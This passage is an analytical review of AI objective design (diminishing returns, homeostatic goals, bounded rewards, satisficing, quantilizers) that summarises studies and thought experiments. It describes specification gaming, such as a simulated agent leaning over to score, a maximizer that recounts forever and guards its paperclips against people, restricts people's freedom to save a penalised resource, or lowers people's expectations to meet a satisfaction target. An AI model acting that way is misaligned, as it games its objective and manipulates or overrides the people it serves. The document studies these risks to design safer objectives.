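Ranking by stated wishes had drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same posts by what people said they wanted, the top ten contained less anger and hostility. But most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. They reordered only about 20 posts per person, so the study cannot show what strong optimization of either measure would do.

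In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X. The accounts people followed tended to post content that matched their stated values (average correlation 0.30), while the values the algorithm promoted tended to run against them (−0.15). This mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study the correlation between Republicans' values and those the algorithm promoted was slightly positive.

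Replies may be part of the reason. People sometimes reply to posts because they object to them, and X's algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly, and their data on what participants themselves liked, shared or replied to cover only 149 people. If their explanation is right, the algorithm could predict replies perfectly and still show people more of what they object to.

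## Would an objective with diminishing returns or a ceiling be safer?

In many of the failures described so far, a measure keeps rewarding more of something after people have stopped gaining from it. Developers could try to prevent this by giving an AI system an objective that rises more slowly, levels off or peaks as people's preferences do. Researchers have proposed several such designs and tested some of them, mostly on small problems.

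### Balancing several goals

The simplest design still maximizes, but it gives each goal diminishing returns before adding them together. This is called concave aggregation, because a curve that rises ever more slowly is concave. With amounts a and b of two goods, the system might maximize ln a + ln b instead of a + b.

Suppose the system has 1,230 units to divide between two goods. The plain sum gives every division the same score. With the sum of natural logarithms, an even split scores 12.84, while 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second score 12.02. If the second good stayed at 154 units, the system would need 2,456 units of the first to match the even split's score.

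That lopsided division comes from a test in *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025). Two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, harvested two goods over 100 steps, with a limit on the total per step. After each step the models saw their reward, which had diminishing returns for each good. In one run, Haiku began with fairly even splits, drifted toward the first good, and from step 11 harvested only that good, ten units every time. Both models often ended up neglecting one good. A hint about balance helped considerably but did not always prevent this.

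The models read about the reward but were not trained on it, so the test shows little about what such training would do. Both are also small models from 2024. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may default to maximizing, or that they may copy their own recent actions. A run that drifts by about one unit at a time and then repeats itself fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

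Concave aggregation also protects only the goods it includes. In the earlier example of friends and exercise, using the right curve made a 2% error in the weights almost harmless. But a good that the formula leaves out can still fall to its minimum.

### Goals with a right amount

Some goods, such as food and water, have a best amount. A homeostatic objective penalizes both too little and too much, similar to how the body regulates temperature. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) recommends homeostatic objectives for biological needs and diminishing returns for open-ended goals such as money. The argument for safety is that once a need is met, a system has little to gain from extreme action.

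Pihlakas tested several learning algorithms on a small grid where an agent could find food and drink. The table shows average scores when the layout changed between episodes. The agents trained for about a million steps, while GPT-4o mini learned only from the messages in its single trial.

| Task | Random actions | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
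| Keep food within a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink within ranges | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The best of the trained agents were nearly perfect at eating as much as possible but no better than random actions at eating the right amount. Simple rules succeeded at both tasks, so the bounded one was possible. Longer training or a different algorithm might close the gap, but a well-shaped objective offers little protection if the system fails to learn it.

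In the *BioBlue* tests, both language models largely succeeded at keeping one quantity near a target. They often failed with two quantities, even though the goals were independent and neglecting one did not help with the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini began increasing its consumption of one good by five units at almost every step. By step 99, it was consuming 325 units per step and was nearly 11,000 above its target.

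### A reward that agents could satisfy without the task

A homeostatic reward can also pay an agent for relieving a need, and the total it pays then has a provable limit. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether that limit prevents exploitation. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides a reward for finishing, they earned a bonus for relieving three artificial needs: to see new views, to grasp an object and to open a door. Each need h ran from 0 to 1, started at 0.5 and grew over time. The total drive was

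D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

and the bonus at each step was the fall in D. If D goes from 0.75 to 0.5, up to 0.6 and down to 0.1, the bonuses are 0.25, −0.1 and 0.5. They add up to 0.65, which is just the starting drive minus the final one. The steps in between cancel, and mathematicians call such a sum telescoping:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) = D₀ − Dₜ

Since D is never negative, the total cannot exceed D₀, which is 0.75 here. Letting a need grow and then relieving it adds nothing to the total. The limit also holds if later rewards count for less.

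Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. They learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, success fell from 20 of 20 runs to none.

The agents did not learn the strategy that earns the most reward. An agent that failed the task could earn at most 0.75 in total, while one that reset its needs once or twice and then reached the goal could earn at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked. The trained agents earned about 0.7, almost all of it from the bonus. Their behaviour stayed close to random, so they had failed to learn the task rather than found a way to exploit the reward. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that even random behaviour triggers the reset often enough to keep the needs low, and that these frequent small rewards obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

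A small penalty for each reset solved the problem. In one comparison, 1 of 20 runs succeeded with no penalty, 3 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. The results come from two simple tasks and one learning algorithm with almost fixed settings, so they may not apply to larger systems. They do refute the general claim that limiting a reward's total makes it safe from exploitation, because the agents abandoned the task even though the limit made that a bad strategy.

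### Good enough on several counts

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. For example, a system might take the first plan that scores above a threshold. A milder version maximizes one goal and only requires the others to reach thresholds.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the milder version to language models. Its method, SITAlign, adjusts the probability of each next word as the model writes, without retraining the model. It seeks

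the highest expected helpfulness, minus a penalty for departing from the original model,

subject to expected harmlessness ≥ β

where β is the threshold. The method gives harmlessness extra weight only when the threshold would otherwise be out of reach. To choose β, the researchers scored answers with a reward model and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. Scores ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 called more than 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher harmless. Beyond that point, a higher score had little left to add.

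GPT-4 also judged the finished answers, and with a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of the leading method for combining several goals. This is good evidence that thresholds can be practical. But the threshold applies to an average, so answers scoring −2 and −22 in equal numbers would meet a threshold of −12. SITAlign also still maximizes helpfulness, so it can still exploit errors in the helpfulness score. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes policies that meet several targets on average and maximize none of them.

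O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, extend satisficing to the whole economy. They argue that AI developed to serve endless growth will pursue it at people's expense, and that AI should aim for "enough" instead. This means meeting several thresholds at once, where a surplus of one thing cannot make up for a shortage of another. Their model is Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", in which everyone's basic needs are met and resource use stays within the planet's limits. They also propose caps on energy use and computing.

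Part of their case is that income adds little to well-being once people have met their needs. The evidence is more mixed than they suggest, since Killingsworth and colleagues found that happiness kept rising with log income for most people above $100,000. But their case for environmental limits doesn't depend on that claim, because a factory's pollution can harm other people even if its customers always want more. A harder problem arises when a society can't meet every threshold at once. If no surplus can offset a shortage, planners need another rule for choosing between shortages.

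### Sampling from ordinary actions

A pure satisficer may accept any plan above its threshold, including a drastic one. Jessica Taylor, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers, which address this by starting from ordinary behaviour. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, such as those people would probably choose, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 0.1, it samples from the best tenth of ordinary actions, with common actions more likely than rare ones.

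Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding the lower-ranked actions multiplies the probability of the others by at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If c(a) is a hidden cost that is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D)/q

This holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. Suppose people take some harmful shortcut once in 100,000 attempts, and it gets the highest score.

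| How the system chooses | Chance of the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Imitates people | 1 in 100,000 |
| Samples from the top 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Samples from the top 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Maximizes the score | Certain |

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization's guarantee fails if the score can also miss unlimited benefits. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden harm of 1,000. The average is zero, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless, but the highest-scoring tenth could consist entirely of harmful actions.

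Carey compared quantilizers with maximizers and plain imitators in three simulated environments. In one, the task was to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, so the maximizer leaned over and fell. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three environments. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, and only when they imitated the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only environment where the guarantee applied.

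Repeated sampling is another weakness. If a system samples from the top tenth separately at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as in the base distribution. Sampling whole plans instead keeps the factor at ten, but then the base distribution has to include good complete plans. A quantilizer also can't do anything the base distribution rules out, which limits its value for problems people don't know how to solve.

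### Certainty has no natural stopping point

Even if value has a ceiling, a maximizer can keep trying to make sure it has reached it. Suppose a system scores 1 for making a hundred paperclips and 0 for making fewer. After making them, it might have a 10% chance of having miscounted. A recount cuts that to 1%, raising expected value by 0.09. Another cuts it to 0.1%, raising expected value by 0.009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if recounting doesn't lower its score, the system has a reason to continue forever. It also has a reason to guard its paperclips against anyone who might take one. Homeostatic goals, such as keeping a temperature in range, have the same problem, since a system can always do more to make sure it meets them.

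A small penalty for effort is a good reply. If each recount lowers the score by 0.001, the system stops after two, because a third would add only 0.0009. A penalty this small works because the score has a ceiling. A system that earned 1 for every paperclip would keep making them despite the penalty. Metoyer's penalty on resets worked similarly. But the penalty has to cover whatever the system uses or damages. If it covers electricity but not people's freedom to enter the factory, the system may restrict that freedom to save electricity.

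Developers could instead accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. But a plan that reaches 99% by building a powerful maximizer would also qualify. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely choose such a plan if it is very unlikely under the base distribution. That is reasonable as long as handing decisions to a powerful AI system is rare in the behaviour that developers use as the base distribution.

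### A ceiling in the wrong place

The evidence does not show where a ceiling should go. Estimates of the income at which people stop benefiting from more vary by region and by the fitted curve, and some data show no such point. An optimizer will forgo real benefits if the ceiling is too low and will be barely restrained if it is too high. A ceiling estimated from small stakes can be badly wrong. For example, on Holt and Laury's curve for gambles, $77 was worth half as much as the largest possible prize.

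Setting the ceiling too low is often safer than setting it too high. If value follows the logarithmic curve, stopping at three times an ordinary income instead of ten loses 1.20 units of value, which is substantial but limited. People would notice the loss and could raise the ceiling later. An optimizer that pushes past the true ceiling may destroy something that nobody can restore.

This reply assumes that people keep the power to raise the ceiling, and it applies only to missed benefits. A floor, which limits how bad an outcome can count, is more dangerous. If a scale treats every pain above a certain level as equally bad, the system's score doesn't improve when it relieves the worst pain, unless the pain falls below that level. An objective with a ceiling but no floor avoids this problem, but severe harms could then dominate every decision.

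### A ceiling that moves

People's standards can also rise after they reach a ceiling. In the simple model of adaptation from earlier, someone who eventually gets used to 60% of an improvement needs 25 units of improvement to keep feeling 10 units better. If they get used to all of it, no fixed improvement is enough, and the system must keep providing more. The evidence that adaptation is often partial therefore strengthens the case for ceilings, though the ceilings may have to be higher. Developers could also set targets for circumstances, such as a dry house, rather than for how people feel about them.

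A system that aims at feelings has another option, which is to change what people want. It could meet a satisfaction target cheaply by teaching people to expect less. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting such influence. Let Δₜ be the distance at time t between people's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. A system is acceptable only if

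Δₜ ≤ δ at every time, and Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ ≤ B

where δ and B are limits that someone has to choose. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but the formula limits how far they are from the baseline. A sudden jump to just under the limit would pass.

They do not specify the baseline, the limits or the measure of distance, and they have not tested the proposal. The baseline is especially important when people adapt to what they receive. Families who get better houses may come to expect better houses. If the baseline is families who got nothing, this change looks like the system's influence, but it would also happen if a charity had built the houses. Comparing the system with another source of the same help would separate ordinary adaptation from manipulation. Kanwal and Tran similarly suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor.

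### More people instead of more for each

Even if the value of each person's life has a ceiling, the total can grow without limit as the number of people grows. Diminishing returns can even strengthen the incentive to add people. Suppose a person with r units of resources has a life worth r/(1 + r), which never exceeds 1. Sharing 100 units equally gives a total value of 9.1 among 10 people, 50 among 100 people and 91 among 1,000. Doubling both the resources and the number of people always doubles the total. So a system that maximizes this total and can create people has no diminishing returns to resources, even though each person does.

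One reply is to put a ceiling on the total as well, but then each life counts for less when more people exist. If N billion people have a total value of N/(N + 8), saving a million lives is worth four times as much in a world of 8 billion as in a world of 24 billion, which many people would reject.

A better reply for most AI systems is to limit the objective to people who already exist, or to the users a system serves. With a fixed number of people, a ceiling for each person also caps the total. But a system that ignored future people entirely could use up what they will need. Developers could address that by limiting resource use, and could leave decisions about population size to people.
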